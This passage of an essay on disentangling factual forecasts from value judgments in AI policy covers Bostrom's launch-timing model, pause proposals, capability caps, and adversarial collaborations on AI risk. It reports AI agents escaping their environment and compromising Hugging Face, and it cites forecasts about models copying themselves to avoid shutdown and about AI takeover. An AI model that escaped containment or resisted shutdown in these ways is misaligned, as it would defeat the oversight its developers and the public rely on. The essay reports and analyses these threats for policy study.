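Some of the other inputs are value judgments. If people value each year 3 percent less than the one before, the best wait at 20 percent risk and 10 percent progress rises from eight months to 2.6 years, because the distant centuries of a long life then count for little. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best wait falls to zero. People may also be cautious about gambling with their lives. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. He models this caution with a curve from health economics on which each additional year is worth less than the one before. This curve lowers the simple threshold only from 97 to about 93 percent.

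Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety research progresses steadily. Before AI reaches the critical level, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it does, they can test the actual system under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research, so he expects rapid progress in the first weeks or months and diminishing returns later. In many of his scenarios, it is best to develop the capability quickly, then wait a few months or years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some, it is even worth speeding up development to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner.

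The best launch date also differs among people alive today. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so by this reasoning they should want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. A treatment for aging that didn't need superintelligence would reduce what everyone loses by waiting.

### Counting people who don't exist yet

From an impersonal view, the main drawback of waiting becomes minor, because the people who die before the launch are a small loss compared with everyone who might live over millions of years if humanity survives. Bostrom notes that he showed in a 2003 paper that even very long delays can in theory be worthwhile from this view if they lower existential risk.

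Suppose Ana takes the impersonal view and Ben the person-affecting one. They agree that launching now carries a 20 percent risk of extinction and that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. They also agree that in each year of waiting there is a 0.1 percent chance that humanity loses its future in some other way, such as a nuclear war. The numbers are invented, and the life expectancies come from Bostrom's formula:

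| Pause | Risk at launch | Life expectancy of people alive today (Ben) | Chance that humanity has a long future (Ana) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1,120 years | 80% |
| 1 year | 18% | 1,121 years | 82% |
| 10 years | 7% | 1,023 years | 92% |
| 29 years | 0.9% | 692 years | 96% |

Both can accept a one-year pause, which is about neutral for Ben. A ten-year pause does good by Ana's values and harm by Ben's, although they agree on every forecast. Ben's ideal wait is eight months and Ana's is 29 years.

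Many people probably hold a mixture of the two views. The ten-year pause lowers each living person's life expectancy by 97 years and raises the chance of a long future by 12 percentage points. Counting both effects, the gain equals the loss if that future is worth about 800 years of life for each person alive now, which is a little over half the value of giving everyone alive a 1,400-year life. Anyone who values all future generations together at more than that should support the pause, so Ben would change sides well before he cared about future people as much as Ana does.

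Forecasts still matter on the impersonal view. If the yearly chance of losing the future in some other way were 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent, Ana's ideal wait would fall from 29 years to 8. She would also oppose the ten-year pause if she thought it had more than about a 14 percent chance of making humanity lose its future, for example by becoming permanent. Grace and wolajacy disagree about that danger, so two people with Ana's values could disagree about the pause if one accepted Grace's forecast and the other accepted wolajacy's.

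### Getting richer and living longer

The case for a launch changes if superintelligence mainly makes people richer instead of letting them live longer. In a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, which Bostrom summarizes, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. How long the planner should run it depends heavily on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

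A simpler gamble shows why. Suppose AI will either kill everyone or make everyone ten times richer. A year of life at today's income is worth 5 units, where one unit is what doubling that income would be worth if extra dollars never lost value. The highest tolerable risk is then the gain divided by the sum of 5 and the gain:

| Value of an extra dollar after income doubles | Gain from being ten times richer | Highest tolerable risk |
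|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 2.3 | 32% |
| A quarter as much | 0.9 | 15% |
| An eighth as much | 0.5 | 9% |

In the last row, people who are already comfortable gain little from more wealth, so they won't risk much to get it. In the first row, they would accept almost a one-in-three chance of extinction. Someone who puts the risk at 20 percent would go ahead in the first row and stop in the other two.

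When Jones lets AI reduce death rates as well, the tolerable risk rises greatly. Earlier work by Jones and Robert Hall, which Bostrom cites, suggests that as societies get richer, extra consumption loses value quickly but extra years of life don't, because people have more to enjoy in them. So two people comparing their risk estimates could first check whether one is imagining higher incomes and the other a cure for aging.

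### Häggström's objections and Bostrom's answers

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the attitude of Bostrom's paper reckless, noting that in some cases it recommends an immediate launch at a 95 percent risk of disaster. He argues that the calculation misrepresents even the people it covers, because many of them care about future generations. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. (He also objects that nobody has asked the world's population for its consent, which is a complaint about how the decision is made and not about its outcome.)

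Bostrom's paper says that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom disown a conclusion that policymakers may act on anyway. He holds Bostrom responsible for working out the person-affecting case first and leaving the impersonal one for a future that may never come.

In replies to other critics online, Bostrom said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view, and that it helps to study one component at a time when ethics is complicated. He also pointed out that several of his earlier papers took the impersonal view, which he considers even further from how governments make decisions. Governments spend much more on services for present citizens than on protecting people in the distant future.

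One critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding human extinction as long as everyone alive enjoys the rest of their days. The ten-year example supports this critic. Governments may well give future generations much less weight than they have under the impersonal view, but even a small weight can reverse the conclusion about a pause. How much people care about future generations is a factual question that good surveys could help answer, but whether policy should follow those preferences is a value judgment.

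### Would a pause hold?

In Ana and Ben's example, the whole world waits and safety research continues. Suppose instead that their country pauses for ten years, but a less careful rival launches after one year at a 30 percent risk. Life expectancy then falls from 1,120 years to 957, and the chance of a long future falls from 80 percent to 70, so Ana and Ben would both oppose the pause. If they disagreed about whether the rival would stop, their dispute would again be about forecasts.

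Bostrom distinguishes pauses by who imposes them. A leading company can use its lead to take extra precautions. This requires no regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, but he thinks current leads are only a few months. A government can impose a longer pause, but if it exempts national security, development may move into the military, with less oversight and a greater risk of a coup. An international ban could prevent this if countries could enforce it, but it would be the most likely of the three to become permanent because development could not continue anywhere.

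OpenAI expects models around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier. If they do, a pause by American companies would soon stop protecting anyone from today's capabilities, though it might still delay more dangerous ones if most progress elsewhere comes from copying American models. Amodei's fear that China would take the lead assumes that Chinese developers could keep advancing on their own. Evidence about how much they depend on American models and chips would help settle whether a pause would delay more dangerous capabilities and whether it would give China the lead.

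Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom describes their proposal as a treaty of unlimited duration that covers advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, told Wiblin in July 2026 that he prefers a moratorium to a pause. Development resumes automatically after a pause, whereas a moratorium lasts until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it. Ord acknowledges that a moratorium could provoke a backlash, or leave many developers waiting just below the limit, ready to race once it ended. But he thinks it could become normal over time and discourage speculative investment, which would make it easier to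 maintain.

Like Ord, Bostrom thinks a moratorium could last, and this worries him. He suggests that when a launch date arrives, people may say "not today", and say it again at each new date. Or the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, even as earlier generations die. Ord and Bostrom would disagree about whether a lasting moratorium is good only if they had different forecasts of whether society would lift it once AI was safe, or different views of how bad a permanent one would be.

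Enforcing a pause depends on verification. In an earlier essay on governing superintelligence, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever of OpenAI argued that stopping its creation would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. Ord thinks people dismiss verification after too little thought. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union proved that they were scrapping bombers by sawing them in half and leaving the pieces where spy planes could see them. For AI, he suggests using chips that report their location, conducting inspections, or having both sides destroy equal amounts of computing power.

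The bomber example shows that rivals can find ways to verify an agreement, but large aircraft are easier to see than a secret training run or a better algorithm. Researchers can study the technical question of how small a training run must be to escape inspectors before any treaty exists. The calculation should also include a value judgment about how much surveillance people should accept in return for a lower risk, since Bostrom warns that a strong enforcement apparatus could push the world toward totalitarian rule.

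### Would a pause make AI safer?

Even a pause that everyone obeyed would be pointless on either view if safety research didn't advance. Bostrom assumes his rates of safety progress, and the best length of pause can depend heavily on them. At a 50 percent starting risk, the best wait in his model is zero if safety work removes 1 percent of the risk per year, but more than nine years if it removes 10 percent. Lifland's belief that making superintelligence safe will take many years therefore doesn't settle how long to pause. A long pause could be worthwhile if the work would take decades of steady progress, but it would only postpone the danger if waiting brought almost no progress.

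A badly designed pause could add risk. Bostrom gives the example of a halt to AI development during which chips and algorithms keep improving. When it ended, developers could make a sudden leap more dangerous than steady progress, and society would have had no chance to get used to intermediate systems. Ord would address this by extending the restrictions to the few companies that make essential chipmaking equipment. A pause that comes too early could also seem pointless and make people less willing to stop later, when stopping would help more.

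Bostrom's preference for a late pause depends on two forecasts. The first is that researchers will learn much more about safety once they have the real system, which seems plausible, though the size of the effect is a guess. The second is that the system is fairly safe until someone deploys it, since his model places the whole risk of a fatal AI at launch. An incident in August 2026 counts against the second forecast. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, and OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development. If much of the danger comes from building and testing a system, the pause has to start before the critical capability exists, even though safety research is less productive then.

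### The proposals for capability limits

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed something close to Bostrom's late pause. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each threshold. In a statement quoted in Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grew.

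Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that perplexity could serve as the measure for a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, and a lower score is better. He hopes that developers can use it to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Developers often report its logarithm, called loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that on OpenAI's own test, loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when models began solving open mathematics problems.

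Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the proposal, publishes Anthropic's own figures and offers to work on shared measures. But he points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and act as assistants. According to The Rupture Brief, his figures show that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss (about 0.904) but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. He warns that if a cap covered only pretraining, companies would expand reinforcement learning instead, which might be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so nobody can compare their losses directly.

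Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress would continue under such a cap. Among open reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 percent as fast as at the open frontier, with a 95 percent range from 35 to 75 percent. If that held for the leading closed models, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would, especially once a cap had pushed companies to put all their effort into the other stages of training.

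A cap meant to allow ten years of safety research before a given capability arrived might therefore allow far less. It could even make AI riskier if Kaplan is right about reinforcement learning. The two sides can settle this without changing their values, since both want human oversight to keep up with AI. They need a measure that tracks what models can do and a way to check it. The Rupture Brief notes that Kaplan's post suggests evaluators embedded in the companies, while the essay by Altman and Brockman names no outside verifier.

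The educator Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thinks the OpenAI principles amount to no limits at all. That is partly a forecast of what companies will do when they reach a threshold. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September despite a real competitive disadvantage, which is some evidence against the forecast. The evidence would be stronger if the company declined to cross a threshold it had stated in advance, with a date and an outside judge.

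### Why the length of the pause matters

Under many of Bostrom's assumptions, a short, late pause that everyone complied with would be good for both Ana and Ben, so a dispute over such a pause is probably about whether it would hold and how much it would improve safety. Much of the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland is of this kind, as is the exchange between OpenAI and Kaplan.

For pauses of a decade or more, values alone can decide the verdict. Häggström cares about people who haven't been born yet, so even if he and someone who held the strict person-affecting view agreed on a 20 percent risk and on steady safety progress, they would still disagree, and no experiment on AI systems would change that. But people can also support a long pause without sharing Häggström's values. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. With a starting risk of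 99 percent, the optimal wait even under Bostrom's person-affecting model is about 16 years if safety work removes 10 percent of the risk per year, and about 36 years if it removes 1 percent. Their dispute with Bostrom could therefore be entirely about forecasts, while Häggström could want the same ban at a much lower risk because of his values.

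## Getting opponents to separate facts from values

Unlike Ana and Ben, who answer every question they get, real opponents may distrust whoever is asking or expect to lose by answering. Researchers have still persuaded some opponents to try separating facts from values, in disputes over a city's police bullets, over power lines and over whether AI will destroy humanity.

### Denver's police bullets

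In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, which flatten on impact. They said officers needed ammunition that would stop an attacker from shooting back. Civil liberties and minority groups objected that the new bullets would cause worse injuries, and the proposed *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974) would have banned them. Both sides called in ballistics experts, who were soon recommending policies while the politicians argued about ballistics.

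The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, who described the case in the journal *Science* in 1976, gave each group its own job. They first found out which effects of a bullet people cared about: how well it stops an attacker, how badly it injures the person it hits, and how much it endangers bystanders. Officials and citizens then rated imaginary bullets described only by these effects, which showed how much weight they gave to each. Separately, experts rated real bullets on the same effects without saying which bullet the police should use. Combining the two gives every real bullet a score:

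$$\text{score} = w_1 \times \text{stopping} - w_2 \times \text{injury} - w_3 \times \text{danger to bystanders}$$

The imaginary bullets avoid the identification problem. A citizen who rejects a real hollow-point bullet may care a great deal about injuries or may be wrong about what the bullet does. An imaginary bullet comes with its effects stated, so the citizen doesn't have to forecast them.

Two decades earlier, Hammond had worked out how to infer weights from ratings. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe a study in which ten clinicians judged the intelligence of 78 patients from inkblot tests. A weighted sum fitted to each clinician's judgments of half the patients predicted that clinician's judgments of the other half well, with a median correlation of 0.85. This doesn't prove that the clinicians were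 computing weighted sums in their heads, and Hammond later admitted that he had relied too much on this one kind of formula.

People in Denver disagreed about how to weigh a bullet's stopping power, the injury it caused and its risk to bystanders, so Hammond and Adelman gave the three equal weight. The bullet chosen this way did better than the standard one on all three. The city council accepted it, and the police began using it.

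In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) uses the Denver decision as an example of how well equal weights can work. Dawes also cites evidence from the University of Oregon, where an equally weighted sum of graduate applicants' test scores, grades and college selectivity had a correlation of 0.48 with their professors' later ratings of them. The correlation for the admissions committee's own ratings was 0.19, though that comparison included only 23 students. But the Oregon weights were used to make a prediction that could be checked against the students' later work, while no later event can show how much an officer's safety should count against a suspect's injuries. Equal weights for values are a compromise, and even what counts as equal depends on the scale used for each effect.

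The new bullet was a third option, beyond the two people had been arguing about. The compromise mattered less than it might have, because this bullet was better than the old one on all three effects. Anyone who cared about those effects would prefer it to the old bullet, however they weighted them.

A dispute over releasing a model might have a similar way out. Suppose Ana and Ben have their original weights and forecasts, and someone suggests giving the model to defenders for six months before publishing it. The new forecasts are invented:

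| Option, compared with withholding the model | Change in misuse | Change in concentration | Value for Ana | Value for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | +2 | −3 | −5 | +20 |
| Release after six months | +0.5 | −2.5 | +7.5 | +22.5 |

Ana now prefers release to withholding, and Ben prefers the delay to immediate release, though they still disagree about whether plague or tyranny is worse. Some AI policies may have no such option. The Denver dispute also had an advantage that AI policy lacks, because anyone who doubts a bullet's rating can fire the bullet and measure what it does.

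Hammond and two colleagues later argued in *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge* that people without an explicit method for dealing with scientific uncertainty fail to separate facts from values, which wastes knowledge and causes needless disputes. This is a bigger problem when the experts themselves are on opposite sides.

### The science court and its referee

Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineer and physicist, proposed a procedure, which the press called the "science court", for disputes between experts. A referee would first collect each side's factual claims, find out which ones both sides accepted, and help them reword the rest so that judges with scientific training could assess them. Experts from the opposing sides would then argue about the remaining claims before the judges, who would report on the facts and leave the policy to others.

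In the late 1970s, the sociologist Allan Mazur tested whether a referee could get hostile experts to separate facts from values when nobody could force them to cooperate. He used a dispute over very high-voltage power lines in New York and Minnesota. Some residents feared that the electromagnetic fields would harm their health. They also resented utilities taking farmland, and in Minnesota the conflict had turned violent. Mazur describes the test in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, a chapter he wrote with Marino and Becker, the two scientists who led the technical case against the lines. He worked independently of them during the test.

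Mazur wanted to keep a question like "How many cancers will this plant cause?" apart from "How many should we accept in return for the electricity?" A factual claim could still take for granted a value both sides shared, such as that cancer is bad. He thought the greater difficulty was that experts under attack tend to phrase factual claims so that nobody can refute them. One scientist wanted a science court to consider whether supersonic planes would reduce the ozone layer by "up to 20 percent". Any reduction, however tiny, would have confirmed this.

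Mazur wrote to Marino and Becker and to four experts who thought the lines were safe, and asked for lists of disputed facts. Only Marino and Becker sent one. It made three claims:

1. Fields of this kind can cause biological effects in people.
2. The fields from high-voltage lines are likely to do so.
3. Nobody can show that any such likely effect is harmless.

Most of the other experts replied that the claims were vague and untestable. "Biological effects" could mean almost anything, and refuting the claim that fields *can* cause them would require ruling out every possible effect. The word "likely" came with no standard for what counted as likely. Refuting the third claim would again require proof that something doesn't exist.

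Marino and Becker then wrote a new list of claims about people exposed for as little as five years to the field of a 765-kilovolt line of a stated design. They claimed that this group would be more likely to differ from similar unexposed people in growth, biological stress, nerve and heart function, and behavior. For each they named measurements, such as height and weight for growth, and reaction time and short-term memory for behavior. A study comparing the two groups could now prove them wrong.

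Two of the opposing experts found this specific enough to judge, and thought it was false. A third still found it almost impossible to judge. He wanted Marino and Becker to state the strength of the field and the length of exposure more exactly, and to commit to a complete list of measurements, because otherwise they could respond to a negative result by asking for more measurements. The fourth didn't comment.

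The claim "An open model could help someone build a biological weapon" has the same defect as the first list. Hong and colleagues' trial with laboratory beginners tested something much more like the second list. Mazur warns that precise claims can mislead too. A difference that chance alone would produce 6 percent of the time doesn't count as significant by the usual statistical convention, so a judge who followed it strictly would reject a claim that the evidence favors.

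The exchange also cleared up a mistake. Marino and Becker had thought that one of their opponents considered it impossible for weak fields to have any biological effect, so their first list began with what fields *can* do. The opponent told Mazur that he didn't believe this. The two sides had been fighting since 1974 with almost no direct contact, and nobody had asked them to compare their positions point by point.

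But when Mazur tried to arrange a debate on the revised claims, the experts who thought the lines were safe wouldn't take part. One called the adversarial approach "anti-science". Another feared it would give Marino's arguments undeserved credibility. Another worry was that a science court might contradict the National Academy of Sciences and disrupt the supply of electricity. Mazur thinks the experts refused because they had little to gain. Established institutions already supported their side, and a public debate was more likely to help the critics.

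Kantrowitz (1995), in *The Separation of Facts and Values*, thinks scientists shouldn't have that choice. He thinks anyone who speaks as a scientist to the public or to officials about policy should be ready to answer questions in public from expert opponents. He argues that people who control both the facts and the decision will be tempted to bend the facts to make the decision look right, especially when their audience has no first-hand knowledge. Under his rule, the power-line experts, whose side had already argued its case in public hearings, would have had to appear.

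Al Gore's 1993 review of the federal government dismissed the science court, citing doubt that anyone could separate scientific issues from political ones. Kantrowitz answers that people can do it better if they try. Mazur's revised list supports him on this point, since a researcher could test the items on it without deciding whether to build the lines. The refusal to debate is evidence against the other half of Kantrowitz's proposal, because a norm with no penalty gives the side that is already winning no reason to comply. A company that can release a model without anyone's permission is in much the same position as the utilities were.

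Kantrowitz also thinks hopes get tested more often than fears. People act on a hope and find out whether it was justified, whereas a fear leads to restrictions that can prevent anyone from finding out. A supporter of rapid AI development could make this argument against a pause. The point is fair for dangers that emerge gradually and do limited harm, but testing a fear of AI takeover could leave nobody able to use the result. Most of Kantrowitz's modern examples of science corrupted by values are warnings of danger, including the warnings about global warming, which later evidence has borne out. Someone can believe in separating facts from values and still favor one side, so both parties need a say in who referees.

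Mazur thinks a credible report on the facts would help everyone who hasn't taken a side yet, even if no expert changes position. For instance, if it found no basis for the health fears, he would expect uncommitted citizens to start supporting the lines.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents do the research together. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* credits the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with pioneering the method and lists its main steps: the opponents identify exactly where they disagree, agree on what evidence would settle the dispute, gather that evidence, and publish the results jointly, whichever side the results favor.

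The Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk in April and May 2023. It released the report in 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025. Eleven participants were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were specialists worried about AI. Over the eight weeks, the typical skeptic worked 80 hours and the typical worried participant worked 31. The skeptics read the main arguments for concern beforehand, and most attended question sessions with AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, where they summarized each other's views and looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds.

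These are the median forecasts:

| Outcome | Skeptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (start of project) | 0.1% | 25% |
| The same (end of project) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes any of several very bad outcomes in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The worried group's median fell by five points, but argument doesn't seem to have been the main reason. Six of the eleven lowered their forecasts. Three of them cited the stronger response to AI from governments and the public after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Another had not become more optimistic, but had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover. The study defined existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse of the population or the world economy lasting a million years, so a takeover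 that left both largely intact wouldn't count.

Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether the groups simply misunderstood each other by asking each participant, at the end, to list the best arguments on both sides. The lists matched well. Both groups wrote, for example, that killing everyone is hard and that the case for concern is mostly theoretical. But a reader commenting online on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the worried group's list began with an argument missing from the skeptics' version, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. Only one participant is quoted making this argument, so the omission may not mean much.

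The skeptics also attributed to the other side the argument that people should be very careful about extreme dangers even if they are unlikely, though its members rarely gave it. This argument is a value judgment about how cautious to be when the probability is small, not a reason to think a catastrophe is more probable, but it was listed among arguments about probability. A referee who noticed this could have asked both groups whether they accepted the value judgment.

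Even if the groups understood each other, they might have disagreed because they expected different things to happen by 2030. The participants and researchers suggested about 250 possible cruxes and turned 33 of them into questions for quick forecasts. One of the best was the question Karger described, about whether testers would find that AI models could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5 percent.

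The figure is so low partly because the average of the estimates people expect to hold in the future has to equal the one they hold now. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1 percent can therefore expect at most a 10 percent chance of ever raising it to 1 percent, however good the question is. The best questions also differed between the two groups. For the worried group, they were about research on making AI safe, and for the skeptics, they were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Both groups would also learn a lot from finding out whether people on their own side had changed their minds.

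Almost everyone expected powerful AI. The median probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically important fields by 2100 was 90 percent among the skeptics and 88 percent in the worried group. But they disagreed about what would follow. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics by 2450. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried group reasoned from the extinction of many large animals after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

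Readers of the summary discussed why the worried group relied more on long theoretical arguments. One suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to use such arguments, because skeptics can point out that nothing of the kind has happened before. Another thought this was probably right, but replied that an argument probably isn't good enough if it can't persuade people chosen for their forecasting record.

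### Why the gap closed over 1,000 years

The groups appear to nearly agree in the last row of the table, but that question differed from the earlier ones in two ways. It covered the next 1,000 years instead of the period to 2100, and it counted other outcomes besides extinction, including badly aligned AI halving the human population and average well-being below 4 on a scale of 10. Because the time limit and the definition changed together, the narrower gap can't be attributed to either alone, and it doesn't show that the groups disagreed mostly about timing.

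The question about 60 percent of humanity keeps the date at 2100 and loosens only the definition. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the two groups' answers to it as closer, which is true of their ratio. The worried group's forecast was about 170 times the skeptics' for an existential catastrophe and 32 times for mass death. But the gap in percentage points grew from about 20 to 31. The formula for a policy's value depends on percentage points, so for that purpose the looser definition didn't bring the groups together.

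There is some reason to think the longer horizon explains much of the change. The skeptics spread their 30 percent more evenly over the thousand years, while the worried group placed most of its 40 percent before 2100. If the skeptics had spread theirs perfectly evenly, their risk before 2100 would be only about 2 percent. This estimate is rough because they didn't spread it perfectly evenly, and because mass death isn't the same as the broader set of outcomes. Asking about both definitions at both dates would show how much the horizon matters.

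These numbers are forecasts of total risk, so they don't show what either group would do about AI. Some skeptics may have wanted the same policies as their opponents. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1 percent chance of losing most of humanity than to a 25 percent chance. A swap test for a particular policy might have shown that some of these opponents already agreed about what to do.

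### What joint work costs and achieves

Most adversarial collaborations are between academics. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 people who had taken part in them and heard back from 29, who had worked on 13 projects. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project, largely because agreeing on methods took so long. One felt anxious at the start because the opponent was far more accomplished. Open conflict was rare, though, and most thought the results were better than in their other research. Twenty-seven said they would do it again, nine of them only under the right conditions.

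About a third of survey respondents said that someone had changed their mind, a quarter said nobody had, and the rest said it was complicated. Participants typically learned when each theory holds. Five complained that their opponent hadn't changed their views enough. Participants often said that the results favored their own theory, but nobody said that the results favored their opponent's. People whose theories did well may have been more likely to answer the survey, or some may have interpreted the results in their own favor.

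The survey probably makes the method look better than it is. Nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, and Tetlock, who also worked on the AI project, is one of the method's leading advocates. Disputes over AI policy may be even harder to settle, because two psychologists who disagree about memory can run an experiment together, but Amodei and Lifland can't observe what would happen both with and without a pause.

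### A protocol for Ana and Ben

The three attempts suggest how Ana and Ben should proceed if they were real, busy and suspicious of each other.

Opponents need a referee whom either side could have vetoed. Mazur could only write letters, but the Forecasting Research Institute paid participants by the hour and moderated about 35 calls, which gave people a reason to keep going when the discussion was frustrating. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, funded the project, and its staff recommended many of the worried participants, so a suspicious skeptic might have wanted a second funder. Experienced referees told Isch and colleagues that they paused heated meetings, negotiated with each side in separate emails and chased people who missed deadlines. One analyzed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which. AI might take over part of the job, as in the psychology dispute that Mellers,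 Yuan and colleagues describe in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. But in a dispute about AI policy, either side might suspect that a model is biased toward the company that trained it.

The referee should ask for things in this order:

1. A written agreement to publish whatever happens, signed before anyone has given a number.
2. A shared statement of the policy, the alternative and the list of outcomes, with every factual claim worded so that some result could refute it.
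3. Each person's weights, given in private, using imaginary cases with stated effects as in Denver.
4. Each person's forecasts with and without the policy, also in private and before any discussion.
5. A summary of the other person's view, along with a guess at their numbers.
6. The evidence that would change each forecast, and by how much.
7. New weights and forecasts after the discussion, with reasons for any change.

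The referee can run the swap test after the fourth step, so that Ana and Ben don't spend weeks on a forecast that couldn't change either verdict. Sorting their arguments by type early on, as *Why They Disagree* does with podcast debates about AI, also helps keep them from mistaking a moral premise for a factual one.

Summaries need a stricter check than the AI project used. The researchers compared the two groups' lists themselves without directly asking participants whether the other side had understood them, and some participants volunteered that it hadn't. Ben should correct Ana's summary of his view until he would sign it, and Ana should do the same with his summary of hers. If Ana can't produce a version Ben accepts, the referee should work on that before anyone argues about evidence. Guessing each other's numbers is a separate check, since people can describe an argument correctly and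 still misjudge how strongly the other side believes its conclusion.

Someone may refuse to take part, often the person whose side is winning. Isch and colleagues suggest inviting a less prominent supporter of the same view, who has less to lose. The referee can also publish the revised claims and invite the absent side to comment in writing. Three of Mazur's four reluctant experts were willing to respond that way.

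If neither Ana nor Ben changes position, they should publish both sets of weights and forecasts, the four results of the swap test, the summaries they approved, and any misunderstandings they cleared up. Kantrowitz would add a plain statement of what nobody knows yet. An official who has to decide about the model can then use their own weights and see which forecasts affect the verdict.

If the medians are typical, participants in the AI project spent about 1,200 hours on essentially one question. Two people and a referee could cover a single policy in far less time, but they would lose the accuracy of combining many forecasts, and Ana's views might not be typical of those who oppose release. They should also set a date for answering the questions again. Most of the AI project's cruxes are about events before 2030, and asking the same 22 people again in 2030 would show whether they change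 their forecasts by as much as they said they would.

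## What studies find about the sources of disagreement

Ana and Ben's numbers are invented, so they can't show whether real disputes are mostly about values or about forecasts. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), the economist Milton Friedman suggested that disinterested citizens in Western countries, especially the United States, disagree about economic policy mainly because they predict different consequences, and only secondarily because they hold different basic values.

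Friedman's example was the minimum wage. He wrote that both sides want everyone to earn a living wage. Supporters predict that a legal minimum will reduce poverty by raising pay, while opponents predict that it will increase poverty by putting people out of work. He added that his conjecture was itself a factual claim, which evidence could support or refute.

### A survey of economists

*Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies* (Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba, 1998) reports a 1996 survey of specialists at 40 leading American research universities. The respondents were 65 labor economists and 69 public economists, who study taxes and government spending. Each rated six or seven policies from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly favor). Separately, they estimated relevant quantities, such as how many jobs teenagers would lose if the minimum wage rose. They also answered four questions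 about their values, covering redistribution, efficiency versus equality, and individual versus social responsibility.

The labor and public economists' policy views were more closely related to their values than to their estimates. The typical correlation between a policy view and a value was 0.53 for labor economists and 0.35 for public economists, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Between a policy view and an estimate, it was 0.18 and 0.13. For estimates that economic theory connects to the policy, the correlations were only slightly higher, at 0.19 and 0.15.

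Fuchs and colleagues also ran regressions, which show how much of the variation in support for a policy each set of answers can account for. Here are five of the 13 results:

| Policy | Estimates alone | Values alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | 2.5% | 51% | 51% |
| Raise welfare payments (labor economists) | 4% | 47% | 51% |
| End a federal affirmative action program | 20% | 28% | 36% |
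| Expand tax-favored retirement accounts | 18% | 19% | 31% |
| Fund schools through states, not localities | 24% | 11% | 27% |

Values alone explained more of the disagreement than estimates alone in nine of the 13 cases. Friedman's own example, the minimum wage, did not support his view. Once economists' values were known, their estimates of how many teenage jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate added nothing to the explanation of their positions.

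But Friedman's example was about poverty, and the survey's minimum-wage question was about teenage employment. Economists who favor redistribution may also expect a higher minimum wage to do more for poor families, and the effect of that forecast on their support would then appear in the regression as an effect of their values. The estimates that best predicted support for a policy were closer to its purpose, such as how much employer discrimination contributes to the pay gap between men and women, how much retirement accounts add to national saving, and whether state funding raises test scores.

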